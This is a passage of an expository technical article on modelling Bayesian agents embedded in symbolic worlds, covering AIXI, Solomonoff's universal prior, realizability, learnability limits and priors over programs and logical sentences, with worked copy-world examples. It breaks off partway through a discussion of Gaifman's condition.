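# Bayesian agents inside symbolic worlds: modelling an agent whose hypotheses are programs, theories and other formal structures

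## The problem: a Bayesian agent inside the world it reasons about

A Bayesian agent is an idealised decision-maker that assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses about the world, updates them by Bayes' rule after each observation, and takes the action with the highest expected value. Economics, statistics and artificial intelligence all rely on this model. Most versions of it place the agent outside the world it reasons about, so that the two exchange only observations and actions. But a real agent, such as a person or a computer, is part of the world, obeys the same physics as the rest of it and is far smaller than the whole. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the obstacles to a theory of such agents, and later work on the subject takes much of its vocabulary from that paper.

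The problem is sharpest when the hypotheses are formal structures such as programs, logical theories or causal models. A program can describe a whole world from its first moment onwards. If the agent lives in that world, the program also describes the agent, including the reasoning it uses to assess the program.

### The standard agent and the copy world

Four quantities define the standard agent. The prior w(h) is the probability it gives to hypothesis h before it has observed anything. The likelihood P(e | h) is the probability of observation e if h is true. The posterior w(h | e) is the revised probability of h once e has arrived, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

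w(h | e) = w(h) · P(e | h) / P(e)

Here P(e) is the probability the agent gave to e before observing it, which is the average of the likelihoods over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. The expected value of an action is the average worth of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability under the agent's current beliefs.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) models an agent that acts in turns. On each turn, the agent outputs an action, receives a percept (an observation and a reward), and adds the action and percept to its history. A policy assigns to each history the next action, or a probability for each possible action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, with later rewards counting for less.

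In a small example called the copy world, the agent outputs a bit, 0 or 1, and the percept repeats that bit. The probability of percept e after action a is therefore 1 if e = a, and 0 otherwise. The percept is also the reward, so the agent does best by always outputting 1. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses this world as the simplest possible environment.

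Suppose the agent does not know the rule and considers three possibilities: the percept copies the action, the percept inverts it, or the percept is a fair coin toss. Each gets a prior of 1/3. Over the next round, outputting 1 has an expected value of 1/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 0 + 1/3 · 1/2 = 1/2, and outputting 0 has the same expected value. The agent picks 1 and the percept is 1. The three likelihoods are 1, 0 and 1/2, so the posterior is 2/3 for copying, 0 for inverting and 1/3 for the coin. The expected value of outputting 1 is now 5/6, and that of outputting 0 is 1/6.

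### World-states and structures

The three hypotheses in that example are rules. One could instead put the prior on world-states, each of which assigns a value to every fact in a fixed list. Each added yes-or-no fact doubles the number of world-states, so 30 such facts give 2^30, or 1,073,741,824.

Fifteen rounds of the copy world make up such a list, with fifteen actions and fifteen percepts. If an agent spreads its prior evenly over all the billion-odd histories and then sees the percept match the action for fourteen rounds, four equally probable histories remain, one for each combination of the last two bits. The agent still gives the fifteenth percept a probability of 1/2 of matching, because under an even prior the first fourteen rounds have no bearing on the fifteenth. After the same fourteen rounds, the agent with three rules favours copying over the coin by 16,384 to 1 and expects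 another match with a probability of about 0.99997.

The comparison is a little unfair to world-states, because any prior over rules implies probabilities for whole histories, and a table of those probabilities would give identical predictions. But whoever wrote the table would have to know the regularity beforehand and enter it a billion times, and the table would end at round fifteen. The rule fits in one line and covers every later round too. This matters most in symbolic environments, where a short rule can generate a history of any length. These are worlds made of discrete symbols that change by definite rules, such as a machine's tape or a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that update according to their neighbours).

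### AIXI, an agent outside its world

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter invented AIXI, the best-known agent with programs for hypotheses. His *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) describes the agent and its environment as two Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on tapes). The machines share two tapes. In each cycle, the agent writes an action on one tape, the environment reads it and writes a percept on the other, and the agent reads the percept. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot access.

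AIXI does not know which environment it faces, so it considers every environment that a program can generate, and chooses

the policy π that maximises Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν)

where the sum runs over all those environments ν, K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, and V(π, ν) is the expected total reward of policy π in ν. The weight 2^(−K(ν)) is the universal prior, which favours short programs. Bayes' rule does not appear in the formula, but its work is there. A policy lays down an action for every possible history, so the best policy already reacts to whatever the percepts reveal about the environment, and it explores when the information will pay for itself. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, are careful about the sense in which AIXI is optimal: no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all these environments with these weights, though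 some other agent may well do better in any particular one.

AIXI is a dualistic agent: it stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with Alexei, a video game player who sees the screen and presses the buttons, but whose way of thinking can't be changed by anything in the game. Wyeth and Hutter likewise call AIXI dualistic because no event in the environment can overwrite its policy, although its actions respond to percepts. In Hutter's picture, the private work tape guarantees this. AIXI can consider a world in which a falling rock is followed by zero reward forever, but it has no hypothesis in which the rock smashes the machine that computes its next action.

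The other half of the dualism is that AIXI is larger than any world it considers, in a sense that comes from computability theory. A function is computable if some program outputs its exact value and stops. It is limit computable if some program produces guesses that converge to the right value, with no known point at which they are close. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) places "estimable" functions between the two. For these, some program can compute the value to any precision chosen in advance.

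The question of whether a given program ever stops shows the difference. One procedure is to guess "no", run the program, and switch to "yes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once and ends up right, but while the program is still running there is no general way to tell whether the current "no" is final. An answer can therefore be limit computable even if no program that must give a single, final answer can compute it.

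In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, since nothing harder to compute can guide the design of a real program. They then prove that AIXI, as Hutter first defined it, is not limit computable. One reason is that actions can tie, as the two actions in the copy world did when both started at exactly 1/2. A program can only approach AIXI's values, so at any finite stage it can't distinguish an exact tie from a very small difference. A version of AIXI that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this problem, and it is limit computable if the definition of long-run value is also repaired. Both versions are still harder to compute than the environments in AIXI's hypotheses, whose probabilities a program can approach steadily from below. AIXI's hypotheses therefore don't include AIXI itself.

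### Realizability

Whether a Bayesian agent ends up with true beliefs depends on its prior. Realizability is the condition that the prior gives positive probability to the process that generates the agent's percepts. Game theorists call this a grain of truth. Under this condition, the agent's overall forecast, the weighted average of its hypotheses, dominates the true process, which means that it gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the true process gives it. That fraction is the prior weight of the true process. Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962, in a theorem restated by Meulemans and colleagues, that under dominance the agent's probabilities for the whole future converge to the true ones, with probability 1, along the history it actually experiences. This holds however much the true process changes over time.

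In the copy world with three rules, the fraction is 1/3. We can score each forecast by its surprise in bits, log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the agent gave to what happened. The agent's total surprise over any number of rounds then stays below log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and one bit of that comes from the first round.

Even when no hypothesis is true, the agent still predicts almost as well as its best one, with the same kind of bound. *Embedded World-Models*, the chapter on this subject in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's web edition of Demski and Garrabrant's survey, lists what can fail: the posterior may oscillate forever, probabilities may not match frequencies, and estimates of hidden quantities or of causal structure may be wrong.

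The oscillation occurs even in a simple case where a fair coin generates the percepts and the agent has just two hypotheses. The first is that the coin shows 1 three-quarters of the time, and the second is that it shows 1 a quarter of the time. Each 1 triples the odds in favour of the first hypothesis, and each 0 divides them by three. The odds rise and fall without limit, so the agent becomes nearly certain of one false hypothesis, later of the other, and never settles.

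Realizability is a mild assumption for AIXI when the agent is outside the world it reasons about. Leike and Hutter call it "rather weak", given how large the class of hypotheses is. But if the world contains AIXI, or another agent of the same kind, the true process is harder to compute than any hypothesis in the class, so the convergence theorem no longer applies.

### What changes for an embedded agent

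Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who is part of the environment she is trying to improve. An embedded agent like Emmy has no clearly defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. These properties have several consequences for her beliefs.

A full model of Emmy's world would include a full model of Emmy. A small agent like her may well be able to hold such a model, because a short program can generate an enormous world and a program can contain its own source code. MIRI's statement that "an agent can't fit inside its own head" is therefore too strong if taken literally, and the same chapter allows for an agent that knows the true physics and the initial conditions. But if Emmy runs the model to see what happens next, the calculation never ends, because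 the simulated world contains a simulated Emmy who is running the same simulation.

The agent's beliefs also change the thing they are about. The chapter's example is a map of a road still under construction, where the builders will see the map and then build so as to prove it wrong. A small change to the copy world has the same effect. The changed world reads the agent's memory, finds the probability p that the agent gives to a percept of 1, and outputs 1 if p is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore gives a probability of at most 1/2 to whichever percept arrives. Even an agent that knows this rule perfectly will forecast no better than a coin toss. A dualistic agent never meets such a world, since its environments have access only to its actions.

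Finally, the agent does not know everything that follows from its beliefs. The standard model assumes that it does. This assumption is called logical omniscience, and Bayes' rule depends on it because applying the rule requires a number for P(e | h). Consider the hypothesis that the percept copies the action if the 10^100th decimal digit of π is even, and inverts it if the digit is odd. This hypothesis is precise, but until the agent has worked out the digit, it cannot tell whether a percept of 1 after an action of 1 confirms or refutes the hypothesis.

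Embedding also changes the form of a hypothesis. A dualistic hypothesis takes the agent's action as an input and returns probabilities for the percept. A joint model of agent and environment has no outside input, as *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) sets out, so it must assign probabilities to the actions too. Meulemans and colleagues call such a joint hypothesis a universe. For example, suppose the percept copies the action in two universes, but the agent always outputs 1 in the first and outputs a random bit in the second. A dualistic agent would treat these as the same hypothesis. For an embedded agent they are different hypotheses, and its own first action is evidence about which is true. If it starts with equal priors and outputs 1, the likelihoods are 1 and 1/2, so the probability of the first universe rises to 2/3.

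Part of the problem now has a mathematical solution. Meulemans and colleagues constructed a class of universes that includes every computable universe and universes containing the Bayesian agents that reason about the class, which restores the grain of truth. One of their two constructions uses reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. These agents still have unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter regard as the serious limitation of the reflective approach. Meulemans and colleagues also leave aside the possibility that the environment rewrites the agent's policy. Their results are therefore not enough for an agent that is smaller than its world and doesn't know the consequences of its own beliefs.

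Defining such an agent involves a series of choices, and the early ones constrain the rest. The first is which kind of structure to use for hypotheses, because this determines what the agent can express. The structures then need prior probabilities, and the agent needs a way to update while it is still working out what they imply. Its hypotheses must include its own actions and other agents that are modelling it. All its hypotheses may be incomplete or false, so it must be able to learn from partial truths. Even a perfect description of a world does not specify which part of it produces the agent's observations, so the agent also needs a bridge rule that does. The remaining questions are how to test whether part of a formal world holds beliefs, how to transfer beliefs and goals to a new set of concepts, and how well working agents perform when they learn their world as a program.

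## Choosing what kind of structure a hypothesis is

Programs, logical theories, causal models and relational models can all assign a probability to the next percept. They differ in how much work this takes and in which facts about a world they can express. The copy world is simple enough to write in all four.

| Kind of structure | The copy world |
|---|---|
| Program | Repeat forever: read a bit, write the same bit. |
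| Logical theory | For every round t, E(t) if and only if A(t). |
| Causal model | In every round t, an arrow from a(t) to e(t), and a table that gives e(t) = a(t) probability 1. |
| Relational model | A device of the class Copier, and a rule that it shows whatever bit the agent outputs. |

Here a(t) and e(t) are the action and percept in round t, and A(t) and E(t) are the statements that they equal 1.

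### Programs

An agent with program hypotheses feeds its past actions to each program, drops the programs whose output doesn't match its percepts so far, and takes a weighted average of the remaining programs' forecasts. This calculation is quick for three programs but never finishes if the agent considers every possible program.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, worked out to what extent a computer can calculate Solomonoff's forecasts. Leaving actions aside, let M(x) be the total weight of the programs whose output begins with the string x. A computer can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−n) each time a program of n bits finishes printing x, so its estimate of M(x) rises towards the true value. The probability that the next percept is 1 is the ratio M(x1) / M(x). Because the estimates of both terms rise, the estimated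 ratio can move either way, and the forecast is only limit computable. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that this seems to undermine the use of such forecasts as a foundation for artificial intelligence, since nobody can build a system that makes them.

No algorithm can compute the forecasts exactly. Suppose some program could. A second program could call it before each round and, like the world that reads the agent's memory, print a bit to which the forecast gives a probability of 1/2 or less. This second program is itself one of the hypotheses, so if it is 50 bits long, for example, dominance keeps the probability of its output at or above 2^(−50). But after 51 rounds the whole string has a probability of at most 2^(−51), which is a contradiction.

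Some programs also print a few percepts and then run forever without printing another. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses, one that copies each action forever and one that does so for three rounds and then goes silent. After three rounds and a fourth action of 1, the agent assigns probability 1/2 to a percept of 1, zero to a percept of 0, and the remaining 1/2 to no percept at all. Rescaling the forecast to add up to 1 keeps it limit computable. Removing the silent programs from the mixture beforehand is harder because it requires knowing which programs they are, and Leike and Hutter prove that for some choices of universal machine the resulting mixture is not even limit computable.

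Programs can generate any computable world, but an agent that looks only at their output can't work out what would happen if someone changed an intermediate part. A program must also specify every percept, whereas an incomplete model can specify the percepts in even rounds and leave those in odd rounds open.

### Logical theories

A logical theory is a set of sentences, and its models are the possible worlds in which all of them are true. The theory rules out some worlds but doesn't determine how probable the remaining ones are, so the agent also needs a prior over models. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) describes the standard construction, in which the probability of a sentence is the total probability of the worlds where it is true.

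Two rounds of the copy world have four bits, so there are 16 possible worlds, and the copying law holds in four of them. Suppose the agent spreads half its prior evenly over those four and the other half evenly over all 16. Each copying world then has a prior probability of 1/8 + 1/32 = 5/32, and each of the others has 1/32. If the agent outputs 1, sees 1 and outputs 1 again, two worlds remain. The one where the second percept is 1 has a prior probability of 5/32, and the one where it is 0 has 1/32, so the agent forecasts a 1 with probability 5/6.

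The law can be written in one line, however many rounds it covers. The number of worlds quadruples with each round, so beyond a few rounds the agent can't list them all and has to reason from the sentences by proof, and a proof can be arbitrarily long. But a theory lets the agent state laws about things it will never observe, or leave a question open by including no sentence about it. Basic logic can't directly express that a percept is a fair coin toss, but in the richer higher-order logic that Hutter and colleagues use, a theory can contain probability distributions.

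*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) studies a trade-off, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, between how much a language can express and how accessible the probabilities over its sentences are. Suppose the language includes arithmetic, which an agent needs for anything beyond simple counting of rounds, and the agent gives probability 1 to every truth about the whole numbers and 0 to every falsehood. A sentence of arithmetic would then be true exactly when its probability is 1. If a formula of arithmetic could define these probabilities, arithmetic could define its own truth, which the logician Alfred Tarski proved impossible. So no formula of arithmetic defines them, and therefore no program computes them.

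A natural weaker option is to require probability 1 only for what the usual axioms prove. Limit-computable probabilities of this kind exist, and an agent can update them non-trivially by Bayes' rule. Mercier and colleagues still consider them useless to a finite reasoner, because it never learns how close its current estimate is to the limit. That may be too harsh, but if it is right, it applies equally to the mixture over all programs, whose forecasts are also only limit computable. Computability alone is therefore no reason to prefer the class of all programs to the class of all theories.

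### Causal models that call one another

A causal model is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, plus a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values. One account of how a Bayesian agent might work internally uses such models, and it starts from how much the agent has to store. For fifteen rounds of the copy world, a causal model replaces a table of more than a billion histories with 45 numbers. Each round needs three of them, which are the probability that the action is 1 and the probability that the percept is 1 after each of the two possible actions. As long as each variable has only a few direct causes, storage grows in proportion to the size of the world rather than exponentially, but that is still too much for an agent that is itself a small part of the world.

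The next step is to reuse pieces. All fifteen rounds have the same table for the percept, and if the action probabilities are the same too, the agent can store one round as a submodel of three numbers and call it whenever it needs a round, as a program calls a function. A submodel can also call itself. The factorial function is the simplest example:

f(0) = 1, and f(n) = n · f(n − 1) for n > 0

Each call can be read as a small causal diagram in which n and the result of f(n − 1) are the causes and their product is the effect. The result of f(n − 1) comes from another copy of the same diagram, and so on down to f(0). The full diagram is infinite because n can be any whole number, yet one line describes it. That line also lets us work out the effect of an intervention. If someone set f(3) to 11 during the calculation, f(5) would be 5 · 4 · 11 = 220 instead of 120. A small agent can describe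 a far larger world in this way, provided the world repeats itself enough.

Updating works by passing messages between neighbouring parts of the diagram. Suppose a hidden switch, fixed at the start, decides whether the device copies or inverts its input. Each setting has a prior of 1/2, and noise flips one percept in ten. After each round, the percept's part of the diagram sends the switch the likelihood of that percept under each setting. If the percept matches the device's input, the likelihoods are 0.9 under copying and 0.1 under inverting. After two matches, their products are 0.81 and 0.01, so the probability of copying rises to 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988. The switch sends this probability to the third round's part of the diagram, where the predicted probability of a match becomes about 0.89.

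Nothing else in the agent's world model has to change, because a bit on a screen is not evidence about the price of petrol. The hope is that most messages also die out after a few steps in a very large model. Exact methods exist for diagrams without loops, but the picture relies on big recursive models, and its proponents admit that the form of the algorithm for these is an open problem.

They treat decisions the same way. Someone choosing lunch only needs the difference in expected value between two dishes, so the calculation can skip most of what they care about in life, which is the same either way. The agent may also store intermediate results. These can go out of date and contradict one another, so the agent will sometimes depart from strict Bayesian behaviour until it notices and recalculates. Most of its variables are latent, like the switch, and whether two agents would settle on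 the same ones is a separate problem.

The standard objection to causal diagrams comes from quantum physics. Experiments that violate Bell's inequality rule out the obvious kind of diagram, in which the results of distant measurements depend only on local causes. A diagram can instead include the whole quantum state as it evolves, but critics reply that this leaves little more than a chain of successive states, without the separate parts that made the model simple. The objection matters for an agent in our universe, but not for one in a cellular automaton, where each cell depends on a few neighbours by definition.

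### Relational models

A relational model describes objects, their properties and the relations between them. Older languages such as Markov logic and ProbLog combine probabilities with logical rules about objects, so one rule about devices covers every device the agent meets. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (Soru, 2026) proposes a version built on knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as "device, shows, 1".

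The model has four parts. Σ is the vocabulary of classes and relations, together with rules about them, and P₀ is a prior over whole graphs. T(G′ | G, a) is the probability that action a turns graph G into graph G′, and O(o | G) is the probability of observation o if G is the true graph. If P(G) is the agent's current belief, its forecast after action a is

P(o | a) = Σ P(G) · T(G′ | G, a) · O(o | G′)

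with the sum over all pairs of graphs G and G′. In the copy world, suppose the agent believes that the device is a Copier with a probability of 0.6 and an Inverter with 0.4, and watches it through a camera that misreads one bit in ten. After an action of 1, it expects to read a 1 with a probability of 0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.1 = 0.58. If it does read a 1, its belief in the Copier rises to 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93.

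The vocabulary's rules settle part of the prior. If every Copier is a Device, the probability that something is a Device can't be lower than the probability that it is a Copier. Soru suggests using such rules to correct the output of neural networks. If a network gives a probability of 0.9 for a cup and 0.6 for a container, the numbers are inconsistent, because every cup is a container, and an extra layer can adjust them until they agree with the rule. Individual beliefs also stay separate. In one of the paper's scenarios, a security camera records a stranger with a box at the gate late in the evening. If the household cancels its parcel order, that one belief changes, and so does the probability that the stranger is a burglar.

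A table of probabilities for single triples has three indices, so with 1,000 names for each position it has 10^9 entries. A table for one triple given another has six indices and 10^18 entries. Almost all of these entries are empty. Soru hopes to estimate the missing ones from related entries, but exact calculation with such models is in general at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle. The proposal also leaves the problem of identity open, since the agent may not know whether two names refer to the same object. A fixed vocabulary can't describe a kind of thing it has no word for. The definition doesn't restrict the form of T, which has to contain the copying rule, so in practice the dynamics would still need a program or a causal model. The paper illustrates its proposal with scenarios and has no measured results, so it is hard to say how much storage and computation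 careful engineering could save.

### The price of a larger class

A larger class of hypotheses is more likely to contain the truth, but it can be too large for any computer to learn. In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied learners that are themselves programs. Such a learner sees the values of an unknown function one after another, and after each value it guesses a program for the function. It learns the function in the limit if it eventually settles on a correct program. Gold proved that no single program can learn every total computable function in this way, where a total computable function is one that some program computes on every input. A computable Bayesian agent that always reports its most probable hypothesis would be a learner of this sort, so the theorem applies to it.

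*Learning Recursive Functions* (Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys the theory that grew out of this result. The obvious method is to go down a list of programs and guess the first that fits the data, which works if every program on the list halts on every input. But no program can generate such a list for all total computable functions, because the function whose value at x is 1 more than the xth program's output at x would be computable but missing from the list. The learner could use a list of all programs instead, but some of those run forever on some inputs. Suppose program 12 has fitted the data so far and is still running on the newest input, while program 40 already fits everything. The learner must wait or switch, and since the halting problem is undecidable, it has no general way to know which is right.

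The proof constructs, for any given learner, a sequence that defeats it:

1. Feed the learner zeros. The sequence that continues with zeros forever is computable, so a successful learner must at some point guess a program that gives an answer for the next position.
2. Run the guesses in parallel until one of them gives such an answer, and make the value at that position different from it.
3. Go back to feeding zeros, and repeat.

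The resulting sequence is computable, and the learner's guess is wrong infinitely often.

Aiming only for prediction doesn't avoid the problem. Zeugmann and Zilles report that a computable predictor can keep its errors finite only on classes that fit inside a list of programs that always answer. Given such a list, for sequences of bits, a method based on majority votes makes at most about 4 · log₂ n errors when the nth program is the true one. That is about 80 errors for the millionth program, while trying the programs one by one could lead to a million. A large number of hypotheses therefore adds few errors, and the difficulty comes from programs that may never answer. Solomonoff's predictor escapes Gold's theorem only because it isn't computable.

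A little information about running time can change which functions a learner can identify. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) first shows that a learner can identify any function in a class from inputs and outputs alone if it knows a suitable time limit for the whole class, such as polynomial time. The paper then replaces this shared limit with a rough upper bound, given with each example, on the number of steps the calculation took. The bound may be off by an unknown constant factor, but with it a single learner can identify every function that a Turing machine computes. The theorem also covers other kinds of computer, provided a Turing machine can simulate them with a limited slowdown.

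A bound helps because the learner can pair each program on the list with a guess at the constant, cut off any program that exceeds the resulting limit, and move on. If the guess was too small, the same program comes up again later with a larger one. In the copy world, an agent with a clock could get its bounds by timing the delay between action and percept.

This only shows that learning is possible in principle. A Turing machine with n states and two symbols has 2n entries in its table of rules, with 6n options for each, so there are (6n)^(2n) such machines. That is about 6 · 10^14 machines for five states and 4 · 10^35 for ten. Papazov and Flammarion also prove that there is no computable bound on how much data the learner will need, even if it observes every move the machine makes on its tape. Agents that learn programs in practice have to search far more selectively.

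For a symbolic environment, these results favour programs with a time limit as the default hypotheses. Writing them as causal models with reusable parts is worth the extra work when the agent must reason about interventions. A relational vocabulary helps when the same kinds of object recur.

### Signs of a bad choice

A poor choice of structure often goes unnoticed until the agent meets data. Suppose the percept copies the action in prime-numbered rounds and inverts it in all others. An agent whose vocabulary has no arithmetic can believe in inversion and record the exceptions one at a time. It will have recorded 25 exceptions after 100 rounds and 168 after 1,000, and none of them helps it predict the next prime round. Exceptions can also be noise, so the rule with a list of exceptions is worth comparing with one that has an error rate. Inversion with an error rate of 1/4 leaves about 81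 bits of surprise over the first 100 rounds, while the rule about primes leaves none. If the exceptions follow a pattern that the agent's hypotheses can't express, more data won't help, and the agent needs a different kind of structure.

The agent with three rules (copy, invert, coin) fails differently in the same world. Round 1 refutes copying and round 2 refutes inverting, so the coin has a posterior of 1 from then on. The coin allows every percept, so it will never be refuted, and the agent will have one bit of surprise per round forever. A hypothesis that predicts nothing can therefore get all the posterior probability simply because the others have been refuted. A logical theory with no sentence about percepts is similar, because all its forecasts come from the prior over models.

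Updates that never finish are harder to diagnose, because a slow calculation looks the same from outside as an endless one. A modeller can check by doubling the time limit and counting how many more hypotheses return a likelihood. If few do, and the hypotheses that matter to the agent are still running, the hypothesis class probably needs a built-in time limit or smaller parts that the agent can update separately.

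## Assigning prior probabilities to programs and to logical sentences

An agent can't give the same positive prior probability to infinitely many hypotheses, because the total would exceed 1. The probabilities have to shrink along the list, so the designer must decide which hypotheses get the most probability. For programs, designers usually favour short ones. Logical sentences can imply or contradict one another, so their probabilities must also reflect these relations.

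### Weighting programs by their length

Hutter defines Solomonoff's universal prior by imagining that fair coin tosses fill the input tape of a universal Turing machine, which can run every other machine's programs. The prior probability of a string x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x. The tosses spell out a particular program of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ), so this chance is M(x), the total weight from the previous section. For an agent that acts, x is a string of percepts, and M(x) is the total weight of the programs that produce x in response to the agent's actions.

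A toy machine for the copy world shows how this works, though it is far from universal. The machine has four programs. On 010 it copies the action, on 0110 it outputs the opposite, and on 10 it outputs 1 in every round. On 11 it reads one more coin toss each round and outputs the result, so the percept is random with even odds. No program is the beginning of another, so the same tosses never count twice. The programs' weights are 1/8, 1/16, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 11/16. The remaining 5/16 belongs to inputs that begin with 00 or 0111, on which the machine runs forever and outputs nothing.

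M therefore loses some probability, which makes it a semimeasure. An ordinary probability distribution μ over bit sequences gives the empty string probability 1 and satisfies μ(x) = μ(x0) + μ(x1) for every string x. A semimeasure may give the empty string less than 1 and only has to satisfy μ(x) ≥ μ(x0) + μ(x1). The difference is the probability that the sequence ends after x.

Semimeasures are admitted because a program can list them. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, starts with a mixture of all computable probability distributions, which would predict very well. But no program can list exactly those distributions, just as none can list exactly the functions that always return an answer. Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's theory rigorous around 1970, used the semimeasures whose values a program can approach from below. A program can list all of these, and their weighted mixture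 is also one of them. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, describes M as a semimeasure of this kind that dominates all the others.

### A bound on the agent's extra surprise

The main guarantee follows from dominance in two lines. Let μ be the distribution that a program of ℓ bits generates. M is a sum of non-negative terms, and one group of them adds up to 2^(−ℓ) · μ(x), so

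M(x) ≥ 2^(−ℓ) · μ(x)

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + ℓ

The probability of a string is the product of the forecasts for its bits, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The left side of the second line is therefore the agent's total surprise, and −log₂ μ(x) is the total surprise of someone who used the program from the start. The agent's total exceeds this by at most the program's length in bits, however long the history.

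For example, suppose a 1,000-bit program correctly determines every percept. The agent's total surprise is then at most 1,000 bits. Each time it gives the right percept a probability below 0.9, its surprise is more than 0.152 bits, so this can happen in at most about 6,600 rounds. The bound doesn't restrict when those rounds occur. It also requires the program to take the actions as inputs. Wyeth and Hutter proved that a universal mixture over actions and percepts together can fail even on copied bits.

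Suppose the agent in the copy world uses the toy machine's weights, divided by 11/16 so that they add up to 1. Its first four actions are 1, 0, 1 and 1, and each percept matches.

| Round | Action and percept | Forecast for that percept | Copy afterwards | Always 1 afterwards | Coin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 2/11 | 4/11 | 4/11 |
| 1 | 1 | 8/11 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 0 | 3/8 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
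| 3 | 1 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 1 | 9/10 | 8/9 | 0 | 1/9 |

The opposite rule starts at 1/11 and is refuted in round 1. "Always 1" has a shorter program than copying, so the agent favours it at first and has 1.4 bits of surprise when round 2 refutes it. After four rounds, copying has weight 1/8 and the coin has 1/4 · 1/16 = 1/64, so their posterior probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9 respectively. If the agent outputs 1 again, it expects a percept of 1 with probability 8/9 + 1/9 · 1/2 = 17/18. Its total surprise over the four rounds is 2.3 bits, or 2.8 without the rescaling, both less than the copying program's length of 3 bits.

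### The choice of machine

Program lengths depend on the machine. Suppose that on another machine the copying program takes 13 bits because the language has no short way to refer to the latest action, while the other three programs keep their lengths. After the same four rounds, the odds favour the coin over copying by 128 to 1. Copying reaches a probability of 8/9 only after 14 matching rounds, one round later for each extra bit.

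This effect is limited for universal machines, because each machine can run a compiler for the other's programs. If the compilers are at most c bits long, switching machines changes the length of any hypothesis by at most c bits. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that the rescaled prior weights then differ by a factor of at most 4^c, however long the history becomes. For c = 100, this bound is about 10^60.

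Hutter regards the dependence on the machine as slight. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists normally count only results that hold for every universal machine. For example, as a run of 1s gets longer, the forecast for another 1 approaches certainty whichever machine is used. This restriction is sensible for theorems about the limit, but an agent has to act after four or forty rounds, when the choice of machine can still determine its forecast. Young (2026) notes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a bad enough choice of machine can make the error bound arbitrarily large.

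A designer who averages over universal machines instead of choosing one still has to choose their weights. Young proved that a mixture of the universal priors of all universal machines is itself the universal prior of some machine. But the agent can update the weights after each sequence and carry the new weights into the next one, so the designer's choice gradually matters less. If one process generates all the sequences, the average extra error per sequence falls to zero.

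A prior can also keep an agent that acts from ever testing a false hypothesis. Suppose 0 is the better output, but the machine has a very short program in which a single 0 brings zero reward forever. If that program has enough weight, the agent never outputs 0 and so never discovers that the program is false. The bound on surprise still holds, because the agent may be predicting well along the history it has chosen. A designer can check for this problem by adding ten bits to the length of one hypothesis at a time and seeing whether the agent's early actions change.

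### Why no program computes the mixture

The previous section showed that no program can compute the mixture's forecasts, so none can compute M either. Leike and Hutter also proved that, in general, no program can approach the forecasts from below, although one can approach M(x) this way.

Sterkenburg takes this as a failure of the whole approach. Putnam had argued that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Semimeasures seemed to avoid his argument because their mixture belongs to the class it mixes, but a more general form of the argument applies to the predictor derived from the mixture. Designers can avoid the problem by using a finite list of programs that always answer, as in the table, but they lose the guarantee that some hypothesis on the list is true.

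### From programs to sentences

One could try to reuse M for sentences by numbering them and writing a 1 at position n if sentence n is true and a 0 otherwise. *Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) gives two reasons why this fails. M ignores the logical relations between the sentences, so even after the agent accepts some of them as true, M can still give positive probability to combinations that contradict them. The programs in M also have to print the bits in order, but a program that derives consequences from axioms doesn't find them in that order. *Logical Induction* (2016) points out that conditioning M on more and more axioms of arithmetic doesn't help either, because their joint probability falls towards zero and the forecasts may become ill-behaved.

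A prior on sentences therefore needs rules of its own. Hutter and colleagues use two axioms for a non-negative function P:

1. If φ is true in every model, then P(φ) = 1.
2. If φ and ψ are never true together, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

It follows that P(not φ) = 1 − P(φ), and that a sentence is never more probable than its consequences. The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that every P of this kind is a weighted mixture of complete consistent theories, each of which implies either φ or not φ for every sentence φ. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) uses this result to describe what a good reasoner's beliefs about logic should be in the limit.

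### Gaifman's condition

These axioms hardly constrain how a general law relates to its instances. Let C(t) stand for "the percept matches the action in round t". Gaifman's condition is that

P(C(t) for every t) = the limit of P(C(1) and … and C(n)) as n grows

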